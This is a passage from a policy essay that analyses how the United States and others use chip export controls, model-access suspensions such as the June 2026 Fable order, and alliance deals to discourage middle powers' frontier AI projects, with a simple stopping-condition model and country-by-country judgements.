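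The Trump administration rescinded the rule within months. Egan (2025) argues in *Global Compute and National Security*, a CNAS study, that the caps had still clearly signaled that the United States was willing and able to control other countries' access to compute. She reports that even close allies were calling for compute from non-American suppliers, but attributes this to Washington's growing use of economic tools in general, not to the caps alone.

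By May 2025 the policy had almost reversed. Under a planned agreement, the United Arab Emirates would import 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. In February 2026 the Commerce Department circulated a draft rule that might have required even allies to invest in American data centres or give security guarantees before buying 200,000 chips or more. Noetra's order would have fallen far below that threshold, while Leicht's project would have needed fifteen times as many. The department withdrew the draft in March without giving a reason.

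In fourteen months, the United States adopted a cap, dropped it, promised one partner a huge supply, and considered and abandoned new conditions for everybody. A government planning to buy chips over four years would have learned that the United States could stop the sales, but very little about when it would do so.

### The June 2026 suspension

On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to its most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. The company could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

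The order gave no details of the danger. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards, which someone could use to find software flaws, but it thought the finding too minor to justify a recall. *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, 2026) reports that the government's broader worry was misuse by military intelligence in China, Russia and similar countries. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, though it can withdraw access again when it sees fit. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that Fable returned worldwide the next day, 1 July.

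Nothing in this account suggests that Washington was trying to stop anyone's AI project. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, argues that export control was the only legal tool immediately available, and that the effect on foreigners was incidental. Leicht agrees that harming allies was not the purpose, but finds little reassurance in this, because American officials had not seriously considered the harm.

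Foreign politicians treated the order as a warning anyway. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said nobody had done anything wrong, but that "we will have done something wrong" by failing to "build out and diversify", according to Bloomberg's *Carney Says Anthropic Ban Shows Risk of Relying on Big AI Models* (2026). The European Commission said such measures must not discriminate, as The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe* reports. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, proposed that the EU pool computing power with Canada, Australia, Singapore and Britain. The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) called the order a step towards normalising such cut-offs.

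The same governments also asked for more American AI. A spokesman said the Commission looked forward to "intensifying" talks with Anthropic about access to Mythos, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026).

### Pax Silica and the draft letter

Pax Silica is an American-led agreement, begun in December 2025, to secure the supply of minerals, chips and other things AI needs. By September 2026 it had 24 signatories. Its main target is China. Gizmodo reports that Jacob Helberg, the State Department official who runs Pax Silica, has spoken of blocking China's Belt and Road Initiative, a programme of foreign infrastructure projects, by denying China the chance to buy ports and highways.

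Members do not promise to give up frontier AI. The EU joined in late June, within weeks of the order to Anthropic, after France at first opposed it. Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026) describes partners who embraced the American plan while seeking more technological independence. An Emirati minister called his country's goal "strategic autonomy through international collaboration with trusted partners".

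The State Department's draft letter of August is more relevant to an independent project, although it was aimed at China's rival organisation. It rules out "membership in duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own", according to The Jerusalem Post's *US to warn partners they cannot join AI coalition*. The draft does not name China, and Brookings points out that the wording could also cover a joint effort by middle powers without China.

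A threat to exclude a country from Pax Silica would work only if membership were valuable, and so far it brings little money. In March the State Department announced plans to put $250 million into a fund, but Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) could not establish how much of this Congress had approved or anyone had spent. In November ten members, including Japan, South Korea and Britain, signed a further declaration proposing five working groups, one on technology security. Exclusion would hurt mainly if the United States later made membership a condition for buying chips or using the best models.

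### China's draft controls

China has begun to claim similar powers. In August Beijing was considering limits on foreign access to some of its leading models, and on 16 October it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft covers deploying restricted models abroad but not using them through websites or apps. It exempts technology that is already public and offers simpler licensing for open-source exports.

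The commerce ministry said that one aim was to prevent misuse and that most AI technology would stay freely exportable. The draft does not ask other countries to stop building models. Its effect on them will depend on what the final list contains and how readily officials grant licences, so foreign governments still have little to respond to. But it could give Beijing some control over AI technology that many of them see as their alternative to American supply.

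### Pressure through other matters

A great power can also punish a country's AI project by hurting the country in another area, which Leicht calls "horizontal escalation". He told Reed that Washington could put tariffs on unrelated goods, end intelligence cooperation, or weaken European security, for example over Ukraine. Brookings also points to tariffs on semiconductors and the equipment for making them, under a law known as Section 232.

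These threats raise L, the loss from punishment, and could work even on a country that had all the chips it needed. Leicht sees no AI policy that would protect against them; a country would have to be stronger in general or have more friends.

These threats are harder to believe because the United States would share some of the harm. Tariffs raise prices for American importers, and allies supply intelligence as well as receive it. A government whose exports already face American tariffs for other reasons may also doubt that giving up an AI project would remove them. Nolan cites unexpected tariffs and the demand that Denmark surrender Greenland as reasons why countries had begun to find American behaviour erratic. Such behaviour raises r in the stopping condition, because states that have done nothing about AI suffer too.

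### What American AI needs from its allies

The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest patterns on advanced chips. South Korea supplies high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the processor and feeds it data. Japan supplies chip materials, wafers and production equipment. In principle, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan could cut off supplies that American AI depends on, just as the United States could cut off supplies that their AI depends on.

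The threats would take effect at different speeds. A chip factory can keep using the lithography machines it already has, so a ban on new ones would mostly limit expansion. Halting memory sales would hurt much sooner, because every new AI processor needs memory. It would also hurt the Korean companies, which would lose their biggest customers.

The blogger guywj argues in *The Future's Not Set* that the Dutch company ASML gave Europe almost no leverage in negotiations over export controls and instead brought it more American pressure. In this account, the United States can escalate in security, finance and trade, where Europe has fewer ways to respond. American law also applies to some chip-making equipment produced abroad with American technology. A Dutch export ban would therefore threaten the United States with the loss of machines whose sale it already partly controls.

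But this evidence concerns one country acting alone, mostly over sales to China, which earned the Netherlands money but were not a matter of national survival. A government might accept greater losses to protect a project it considered essential.

### Leicht's shield

Leicht proposes to pool these strengths in a "coercion shield". If the United States stopped selling chips to the project, the coalition would restrict supplies of lithography machines, raw materials and, if East Asian countries had joined, memory. The threat is aimed at Nvidia as much as at the White House. Nvidia has influence in Washington, wants many customers, and would lose its business if it could not get its chips made. Leicht hopes it would lobby for the coalition.

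The demand is modest, since the United States would only have to keep selling. Leicht expects Americans to tolerate a project they assume will fail rather than risk their own chip supply. But they would become less sure of its failure as the project advanced. Once it had a model worth fearing, American intelligence agencies might accept an interruption to their own chip supply to stop it.

The coalition might also lack important members. Leicht thinks the EU, Canada and Australia could start soon, but doubts that Japan, South Korea or Britain would reliably join, partly because they need American security guarantees. Without Japan and South Korea, the coalition would lose its control over memory chips, the component Americans would miss soonest, and much of its control over chip materials.

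Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* (2026), a memo based partly on a workshop held that June, warns that a country may be able to use its leverage only once, because its customers will then look for other suppliers. Using it once may still be enough to keep a project going. Suppose, in the first worked example, that the shield this leverage provides cuts the chance of punishment for continuing from 0.8 to 0.7. Stopping would then avoid an expected loss of only 7.2, which is less than the project's value of 8, so the country continues. If the shield has stopped working by the time half the cost is paid, the expected loss avoided by stopping returns to 8.4, but the project is now worth 9, so the country still continues.

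This works only if the money already spent makes the project less vulnerable. A country that already has all its chips is less vulnerable, but one that expects them in yearly batches would need protection for all four years. Leicht's coalition would therefore benefit from buying early, although Nvidia may not have enough chips to sell.

The United States could also buy off members one at a time. Leicht imagines it offering Britain large data-centre investments and broad exemptions from export controls. The Emirati agreement would bring 2 million chips over four years, two thirds of what Leicht's entire coalition would need, which gives an idea of how generous such an offer could be. The Stanford memo also predicts that Washington will use separate deals to prevent an independent group from forming.

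Leicht proposes requiring members to commit most of their money, staff and infrastructure irreversibly, so that a country that left would lose its stake. This would discourage leaving, but it would not oblige the Dutch government to refuse an export licence for an American customer. Each state would still make that decision separately, under whatever pressure Washington could apply.

guywj would use the pooled leverage to bargain for access to American models first, and would build a model only if that failed. This is much cheaper, and it would test whether the coalition could hold together. It does, however, sit badly with the warning that leverage may work only once. If American companies found other suppliers after the first confrontation, the coalition would have less left to protect a project later. Brookings advises against threatening to withhold supplies at all, because it would provoke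 the confrontation that middle powers want to avoid. It prefers to treat mutual dependence as a reason for both sides to hold back.

### Do cut-offs discourage independent projects?

Cutting off a country's access to foreign models should give it more reason to want its own. If it loses access to chips instead, it may want its own model just as much, but it is less able to build one.

In the first worked example, the project was worth 8 and stopping avoided a loss of 8.4, so the state stopped. If cutting off its access to models raises the value of success from 20 to 24, the project is worth 10 and the state continues. If cutting off chips then halves the chance of success to 0.25, the project is worth 4 and the state stops. Losing access to the best models also slows a new project as well as motivating it, because those models are also the best coding agents.

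The events of 2026 support the first half of this reasoning only weakly. Politicians called for independence within days of the June order. But the EU had published its technology package on 3 June, nine days before the order. The package aims to triple Europe's data-centre capacity in five to seven years and, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Europe Tackles Tech Sovereignty*, to ensure that no supplier holds a "kill switch" over sensitive public services. Canada had also launched its strategy before the order, and in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Transcript* of the event, Carney calls for "safe, reliable, and sovereign AI". Noetra won its public tender on 30 June, so its planning must have begun before the suspension.

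The order may have strengthened support for these plans, but it did not create them, and none is a project on Leicht's scale. The European package targets €422 billion over ten years for everything from chips to software, but its financing is not confirmed. Its rules for cloud services would apply a strong requirement for European control to only about a tenth of contracts.

Countries have mostly hedged. A Cohere executive told Axios that governments were deciding to work with the Americans where they could and "build around what we can't". Cohere has an interest in saying this because it sells AI to governments that want an alternative, but governments' actions fit the description. The EU, for example, joined Pax Silica and sought access to Mythos while promising European alternatives. The Stanford memo predicts that most countries will combine guaranteed access to foreign models with cheaper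 domestic ones suited to their languages and needs. Sandra Wachter, an Oxford professor whom Nolan interviewed, recommends smaller and more efficient models, and doubts that closing a gap of a few percentage points would justify an all-out race.

Five months is too short to tell, since planning and building a large data centre can take years. A second suspension, particularly one aimed at an ally, might persuade treasuries that have so far been unwilling to pay.

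The effect of withholding chips has been observed for longer, but in a country much larger than any middle power. The United States has restricted AI chip sales to China since 2022, and China has responded with close to $100 billion for its own chip industry through a state fund. DeepSeek still released a model about as good as OpenAI's o1 little more than four months after o1 came out, though its chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, said that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". The controls apparently slowed Chinese developers and encouraged China to replace the chips it could not buy. Similar controls would slow a middle power's developers just as much, and the country would find it much harder to replace the chips.

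That difference could leave allies worse off than a rival. According to Leicht, American officials have hesitated to restrict China's access to chips partly because they fear pushing it to become self-sufficient. They have less reason to fear that Canada or Australia would do the same.

### Chinese chips and open-weight models

A second supplier of chips would weaken American control, much as French and German firms weakened it in the nuclear market until their governments backed out. Egan thinks Chinese investment could eventually provide one. But China has its own developers to equip, and a country that built its project on Chinese chips would depend on China instead of the United States. It might also lose its place in Pax Silica and any remaining access to American technology.

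Chinese open-weight models already matter more, and they affect the decision to stop in opposite ways. They make an independent project less necessary, which lowers V and makes a threat more likely to work. But they also raise s by making a project easier to start, because the country can run open-weight coding agents if American companies refuse to sell theirs.

Which effect matters more depends on how far the best closed models pull ahead. If open models stay close, as they might, few countries will need a frontier project and a great power will have little reason to stop one. Leicht fears that the United States will instead keep its best models for itself and a few chosen buyers. Developers elsewhere could not then copy those models' answers or see what they were trying to match, and a model a few months behind would be no substitute. He thinks a middle-power project is worthwhile only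 in that case.

Open weights would also be a less dependable fallback if China adopted its draft controls and applied them strictly. Countries could keep models they had already downloaded, but those would soon fall behind, and Beijing would help decide whether they got newer ones.

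## Which countries would stop, and what they would have to be promised

South Korea gave up its plutonium plant while American troops and nuclear weapons were in the country to deter North Korea. It may still have wanted its own bomb, but the American weapons already provided much of the deterrence it would have gained from one. A country that gave up a frontier AI project would also want a substitute for what the project would have provided.

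The nuclear umbrella is only a loose guide to what countries could be promised in return for stopping their AI projects. A protector has to honour a nuclear guarantee only in a war, whereas a country that runs its factories and cyber defences on foreign AI needs the supply every day. This makes the promise easier to test, because each month of service is some evidence that the supplier keeps its word. South Korea could never observe whether the United States would risk a nuclear war for Seoul. But daily supply also gives the supplier many more chances to break the promise, including in small ways that are awkward to protest.

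The substitute also has to keep improving. An old warhead still deters, but Leicht argues in *Import Imperatives* that firms with weaker AI would lose business to rivals with better systems, and that governments would struggle against better-equipped attackers. Some governments also want independence, which foreign access cannot provide. South Korea's science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, has said the country needs its own frontier model to avoid becoming subordinate to others, according to The Korea Herald's *Science ministry to inject $3.49 bl for AI model* (2026).

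Such an offer adds one term to the stopping condition. Let G be the value of what the great power offers in return for stopping, and p the chance that it delivers, both as the threatened state sees them. Stopping is then better when

(q − r) × L + p × G > V

G covers only new benefits. If the country already buys American models and would lose them by continuing, that loss belongs in L.

### Access to American models

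Leicht proposes that governments sign long-term agreements with the main AI developers, covering both supply to the state and the terms on which private firms can buy. He considers three ways in which the supply could fail:

- The supplier could raise prices or keep its best version back. Being able to switch to a competitor is a fairly good protection against this.
- It could ration access when computing power is short, perhaps because it wants the chips for a training run. Nobody can stockpile AI services, so the buyer would need suppliers in several places or data centres of its own.
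- It could cut the buyer off. Leicht suggests running essential services in a secure domestic data centre and keeping a weaker allied developer, such as Mistral, as a fallback.

Leicht thinks a complete cut-off would ruin the exporting country's credibility and its companies' business for a long time, which is a reason to believe a promise not to impose one. The June 2026 suspension weakens this argument somewhat.

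Washington can also withdraw access without issuing an order. In late September 2026 the White House asked American developers to stop giving new models to Britain's AI Security Institute for testing, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant, which relayed reports by The Telegraph and Politico. The companies did not object, and Anthropic restricted the institute's access to Claude Mythos 5.1. Washington reversed itself in October. Britain is about as close to the United States as any ally, yet a request was enough to interrupt its access. The quick reversal is mildly reassuring, but no agreement seems to have required it, so it depended on American goodwill.

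Other allies had less to lose. *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in July that only a few countries, including Britain, had at first been allowed even to evaluate Anthropic's Mythos, and that American policy had swung between export controls and wider access.

Chatham House advises countries that align with a superpower to put access guarantees in writing, and to specify the conditions under which either side may suspend them. A promise of six months' notice might be worth more than a promise never to suspend access, which no president could credibly make. Notice would give the buyer time to move essential work elsewhere. Approval by Congress would also help, for the reasons Miller gave about nuclear agreements.

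The United States would want promises in return. Leicht expects that if great powers come to treat AI as a military asset, they will share it only with indispensable partners that can keep it from leaking (*In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?*, 2025). The San Francisco Declaration, which members of Pax Silica signed in November 2026, is a small step in that direction. Its signatories promised to protect AI technology that would give hostile states a military or intelligence advantage (박, *미국, 中 견제용 'AI 공급망 보호' 협정 동맹국들과 체결*, 2026), but it imposes no immediate trade restrictions (Radar Digital, *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security*, 2026).

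### Chips and data centres

According to Chatham House, the United Arab Emirates has already given up hopes of full technological independence in exchange for privileged access to American AI, as the first foreign partner in the Stargate data-centre programme. It could bargain for good terms because it had money and energy to offer.

Supplying hardware makes a promise more believable because hardware is hard to take back. Once the chips are running in Abu Dhabi, a change of policy in Washington does not remove them, and American companies that have paid for buildings there will lobby against a dispute between the two governments. The United States can still refuse to license the next shipment, which would begin to hurt within a few years because chips become outdated quickly.

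Chips that run models can also train them, so a great power that rewards a country for stopping by sending it half a million advanced chips also raises s, the chance that a revived project would succeed. The 1994 agreement with North Korea partly avoided this problem by offering reactors less suited to making bomb material, but no comparable choice exists among advanced AI chips. American companies could operate the data centres and control what runs on them. This would be safer for Washington, but the offer would be worth less to the host, which would again depend on somebody else's decisions.

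### A share of the gains

*Demonstrating Restraint* points out that other countries would benefit if the United States used powerful AI to cure diseases. But they would benefit whether or not they had stopped their own projects, so the prospect gives them little reason to stop.

Money is easier to make conditional. Leicht argued in 2025 that if great powers sell AI much as oil producers sell oil, a middle power mainly needs enough income to buy it. A great power could therefore offer part of its AI companies' profits, perhaps through shares held in a fund abroad, but it could later tax the dividends or freeze the fund. Paying everything at the start would remove that risk, but the recipient could then restart its project. Yearly payments divide the risk between the two sides, though they let either side end the deal after any payment.

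### Limits on the leading state's own AI

*Demonstrating Restraint* is about how Washington could convince its adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, so that they don't start a war out of fear. A country deciding whether to end its AI project would have similar doubts about such a promise.

The paper gives two main reasons to doubt the promise. Penalties that restrain the United States today might seem trivial once AI had made it far richer and more powerful. And the officials who made the promise might leave office, or change their minds when dominance came within reach.

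Suppose a future American government would gain 50 from breaking the promise and lose 10 in reputation. A solemn public pledge would then do little to restrain it. Spending heavily now to demonstrate good intentions would not help either, because a government that planned to exploit its lead would be just as willing to pay for a few years of trust. The spending also would not deter a later breach, since the money would be gone either way.

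Escrow looks better, according to the paper. The United States would hand over assets and get them back only if it kept its promise. In this example, assets worth 45 would be enough, because the United States would then lose 55 in total by breaking the promise. But few governments would deposit that much, and the gain from breaking the promise could grow after the deposit.

A more ambitious approach is to make the abuse impossible. Developers could train models to refuse to help violate another country's sovereignty, or leave out the most threatening abilities. *Demonstrating Restraint* acknowledges several obstacles. Nobody can yet make a model refuse reliably. Foreign governments would have to check every known model and make sure there were no secret ones. Even a model that always refused might help build a successor that didn't, or invent something that people could misuse without the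 model's help.

The paper presents a combination of several weaker measures as more promising. Adversaries may doubt that AI could bring such dominance, and would then need less reassurance. The promise may also only have to last until they catch up. Japan or Canada would presumably need even less reassurance, since they worry more about unfair terms than about destruction. But a country asked to stop would be giving up its means of catching up, so it could take less comfort from a temporary promise.

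### Five groups of countries

The judgements below assume that the United States makes the threat, because it controls most of the chips, and that it wants to end frontier training but not all AI work.

**South Korea and Japan** have American defence treaties and host American troops, so L is large. Their leaders fear abandonment more than overthrow, which keeps r fairly low while the alliance looks sound. But the United States would hurt itself by punishing them, because it needs their bases, memory chips and materials. This lowers q, much as the Afghan war did for Pakistan.

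South Korea has the most explicit frontier plan of any middle power. The government intends to invest 4.7 trillion won, including 3.9 trillion for 10,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips (Nam, 2026, *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*). Companies would have to match the investment. President Lee confirmed the plan in November (Stan, 2026, *‘We will invest 21.3 trillion won’*). The plan still needed parliament to approve the 2027 budget in December, after which the government could choose a lead developer by February (iFeng, 2026, *韩国拟推4.7万亿韩元专项计划，明年3月起研发前沿AI大模型*). At the rate assumed earlier for Japan's cluster, 10,000 chips would pass the Californian threshold in just under four months.

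The United States might not object to South Korea's project, since its stated aim is to compete with the leading Chinese open models. If it did object, South Korea could use those Chinese models instead, but they could not replace American protection.

**The EU, Canada and Australia** also depend on the United States for defence, though France has nuclear weapons. Together they have a large market, and the Netherlands makes the machines that print advanced chips. This lowers q as long as they act together. European leaders fear losing American support against Russia, but they have learned from several years of tariffs and abrupt decisions that giving way may not end the pressure. r is therefore higher than for Japan.

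On 2 December 2026 seven European countries launched a joint laboratory, the European Future AI Lab, which the Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026) presents as a step for "sovereign" AI research. It will start with more than €1 billion and should begin work in the second quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*. Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* (2026) reports that private partners have committed €800 million over five years and that governments will supply computing time. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU proposes €50bn Sovereign Tech Equity Fund for AI and quantum*, reports that Brussels is also considering a €50 billion technology fund. Even that would be about a tenth of Leicht's estimate for a frontier developer, and the fund would also have to cover other technologies.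 An EU envoy quoted in Euronews' *Europe has 12-18 months to catch up with US and China* (2026) gave Europe a year to eighteen months to catch up, and the laboratory will spend part of that time getting started.

**The Gulf states** have the money for a large project and host American bases. Their rulers fear unrest at home and Iran, which fired on them in 2026. American arms and intelligence help against both, so L is high. The Emirates and Saudi Arabia back their own models, Falcon and ALLaM, but rely on American chips for large-scale work. The Emirates and Qatar signed the San Francisco Declaration (Combs, 2026, *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*). China is their main alternative to the United States, but its shortage of advanced chips limits what it can offer. A Gulf government would probably give up frontier training if offered enough in return,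 as the Emirates arguably have already.

**India** has no protector whose support it could lose. It has nuclear weapons and buys arms from Russia, France and the United States. In 2025 Leicht cited India as an example of a country that stays on reasonable terms with China while its economy depends heavily on American technology companies. It has since also signed the San Francisco Declaration, so that balance may be shifting. The government subsidises chips for domestic developers and chose one, Sarvam AI, to build a national model.

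The United States has leverage over India mainly through chips, trade and investment, so L is somewhere in the middle. India tested nuclear weapons in 1974 and 1998 despite foreign opposition, and a public demand to stop would probably make an AI project more popular there. The United States would be more likely to succeed by quietly refusing chip licences, which would lower s, than by making a threat.

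**Russia, Iran and North Korea** already live under heavy sanctions, and the United States bars them from buying its advanced chips, so it has little left to threaten them with short of force. Their rulers have reason to think that sanctions would continue even if they stopped their AI projects, so they would gain very little by stopping. Russia could also answer an attack with nuclear weapons. Russian companies train their own models, and Iran has announced a national AI platform, but none of the three countries is known to be near the frontier. They could still turn to smuggled chips, Chinese suppliers and open-weight models. The limits discussed in *Demonstrating Restraint* are meant for governments like these, which fear for their survival and have the least reason to believe American promises.

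| | South Korea and Japan | EU, Canada and Australia | Gulf states | India | Russia, Iran and North Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security ties | US treaties and troops | US treaties; French nuclear weapons | US bases and arms | No protector; own nuclear weapons | Hostile to the US |
| AI supply | US chips and cloud | US chips and cloud | US chips, partly by state agreement | US chips | Smuggled or Chinese chips |
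| Model effort, late 2026 | Korean frontier plan; Japanese industrial models | New joint laboratory; Mistral; Cohere | Falcon; ALLaM | Subsidised national model | Russian models; little known elsewhere |
| Outside options | Chinese open models; joining a coalition | Pooling money and supply-chain leverage | Limited Chinese supply | Playing suppliers off against each other | China; open models |
| Rulers' main fear | Abandonment | Abandonment; further American demands | Iran; unrest at home | Foreign control | Overthrow |
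| Loss threatened (L) | High | Medium | High | Medium | Low, except for force |
| Punished if it continues (q) | Medium | Low if united | Medium | Low to medium | High |
| Punished if it stops (r) | Fairly low | Medium | Fairly low | Medium | High |
| Likely answer to a threat | Stop, if promised access and protection | Continue if united | Stop for a good price | Resist or delay | Continue as far as they can |

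The ratings are rough. In particular, nobody has tested q for AI in any of these countries.

### An ally and a coalition

An ally with an American defence treaty might value success at 30, with a 0.3 chance of success and a remaining cost of 3, so V is 6. The threatened loss is 15, and the ally puts the chance of suffering it at 0.5 if it continues and 0.2 if it stops. Stopping avoids an expected loss of 4.5, which is less than 6, so the ally continues.

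Washington then offers guaranteed access to its best models. The ally values this access at 5 and thinks the promise has a 0.6 chance of holding. That adds 3 to the left side, for a total of 7.5, so the ally stops.

This result depends on trust. If p fell below 0.3, the ally would go back to its project even if the threat had not changed. Two smaller doubts together can have the same effect. If only p changes, falling to 0.4, the left side is still 6.5, and if only r changes, rising to 0.25, it is 6.75. If both change, it is 5.75 and the ally continues its project. One abrupt suspension could plausibly cause both changes, since a government that breaks its promise of access also looks more likely to punish a country that has complied.

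Suppose a coalition has some leverage of its own. Success is worth 40, its chance is 0.25 and the remaining cost is 2, so V is 8. The threatened loss is 12, with a chance of 0.6 if the coalition continues and 0.3 if it stops, since its members expect some tariffs anyway. Stopping therefore saves 3.6. An access offer worth 6, with a 0.5 chance of being kept, brings the total to 6.6, which is less than V, so the coalition continues. The promise would have to be considerably more reliable to change that by itself, because even with p at 0.7 the total is only 7.8.

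Washington could do better by making a separate deal with one member. If that member's departure cuts the project's chance of success from 0.25 to 0.2, V falls to 6. The others then stop because the project is no longer worth the risk, even though their opinion of the threat and the promise has not changed.

The coalition example treats several governments as one, which makes the coalition look more resilient than it would be. Each member would weigh its own share of the project against the punishment it would face, and the most exposed member might leave long before the group as a whole had reason to stop.

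### Dissuaded, or just unable?

In the ally's example, if the chance of success were 0.1 instead of 0.3, the project would be worth nothing and the ally would have no reason to pursue it. If the United States had also issued a threat, outsiders might well call the ally's restraint successful deterrence.

Most middle powers are probably in this position today. Leicht argues that they lack the money, energy, chips and staff, and that their most ambitious plans would only match the computing capacity the United States had a year earlier. South Korea's 10,000 chips are one three-hundredth of the number Leicht budgets for an allied project.

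Japan's government, for example, chose to support models for factories because catching up with American and Chinese companies in the most advanced systems had become increasingly hard, according to a Nikkei report relayed in iFeng's *黄仁勋亲临站台 软银索尼本田等44家日企联手搞AI* (2026). No American threat is known to have played a part. If Washington had warned Tokyo in 2025 against building a frontier model, the same decision would now look like compliance with that warning.

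Existing projects can also retreat from the frontier without outside pressure. South Korea's older programme aimed for about 95 percent of the performance of the leading models. Lee (2026), in *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*, reports that the government has since acknowledged how much rapid progress elsewhere has changed the competition. The programme is now turning towards particular industries, while the new frontier project takes over the goal of competing with the leading models. Leicht warns that such projects tend to fail slowly, because governments dislike admitting that they have wasted money. A quiet change of aims is therefore poor evidence that a government was responding to outside pressure.

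Denying countries chips makes it harder to distinguish those that are unable to build a model from those that have been dissuaded. A country that cannot afford the chips is unable to build one. If it has the money but cannot get an export licence, American policy has stopped it without dissuading its government.

It would be better evidence of dissuasion if a government committed money and chips to a project, received a threat and then cancelled while it could still have continued. Internal records would help, as they did for South Korea in 1975, and so would a restart after the threat had gone. South Korea may become the first country where anyone could look for such evidence, since it has a budget, a planned chip purchase and a start date of March 2027. Even there, a cancellation could have other causes, such as a disappointing model or companies declining to match the government's money.

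The difference between states that can't build frontier AI and states that agree not to would begin to matter if it became cheaper or several countries pooled their budgets. States that had only lacked the means could then start, and they would have made no promise to stop. A great power that had mistaken their inability for obedience might not have offered them anything in return for such a promise.
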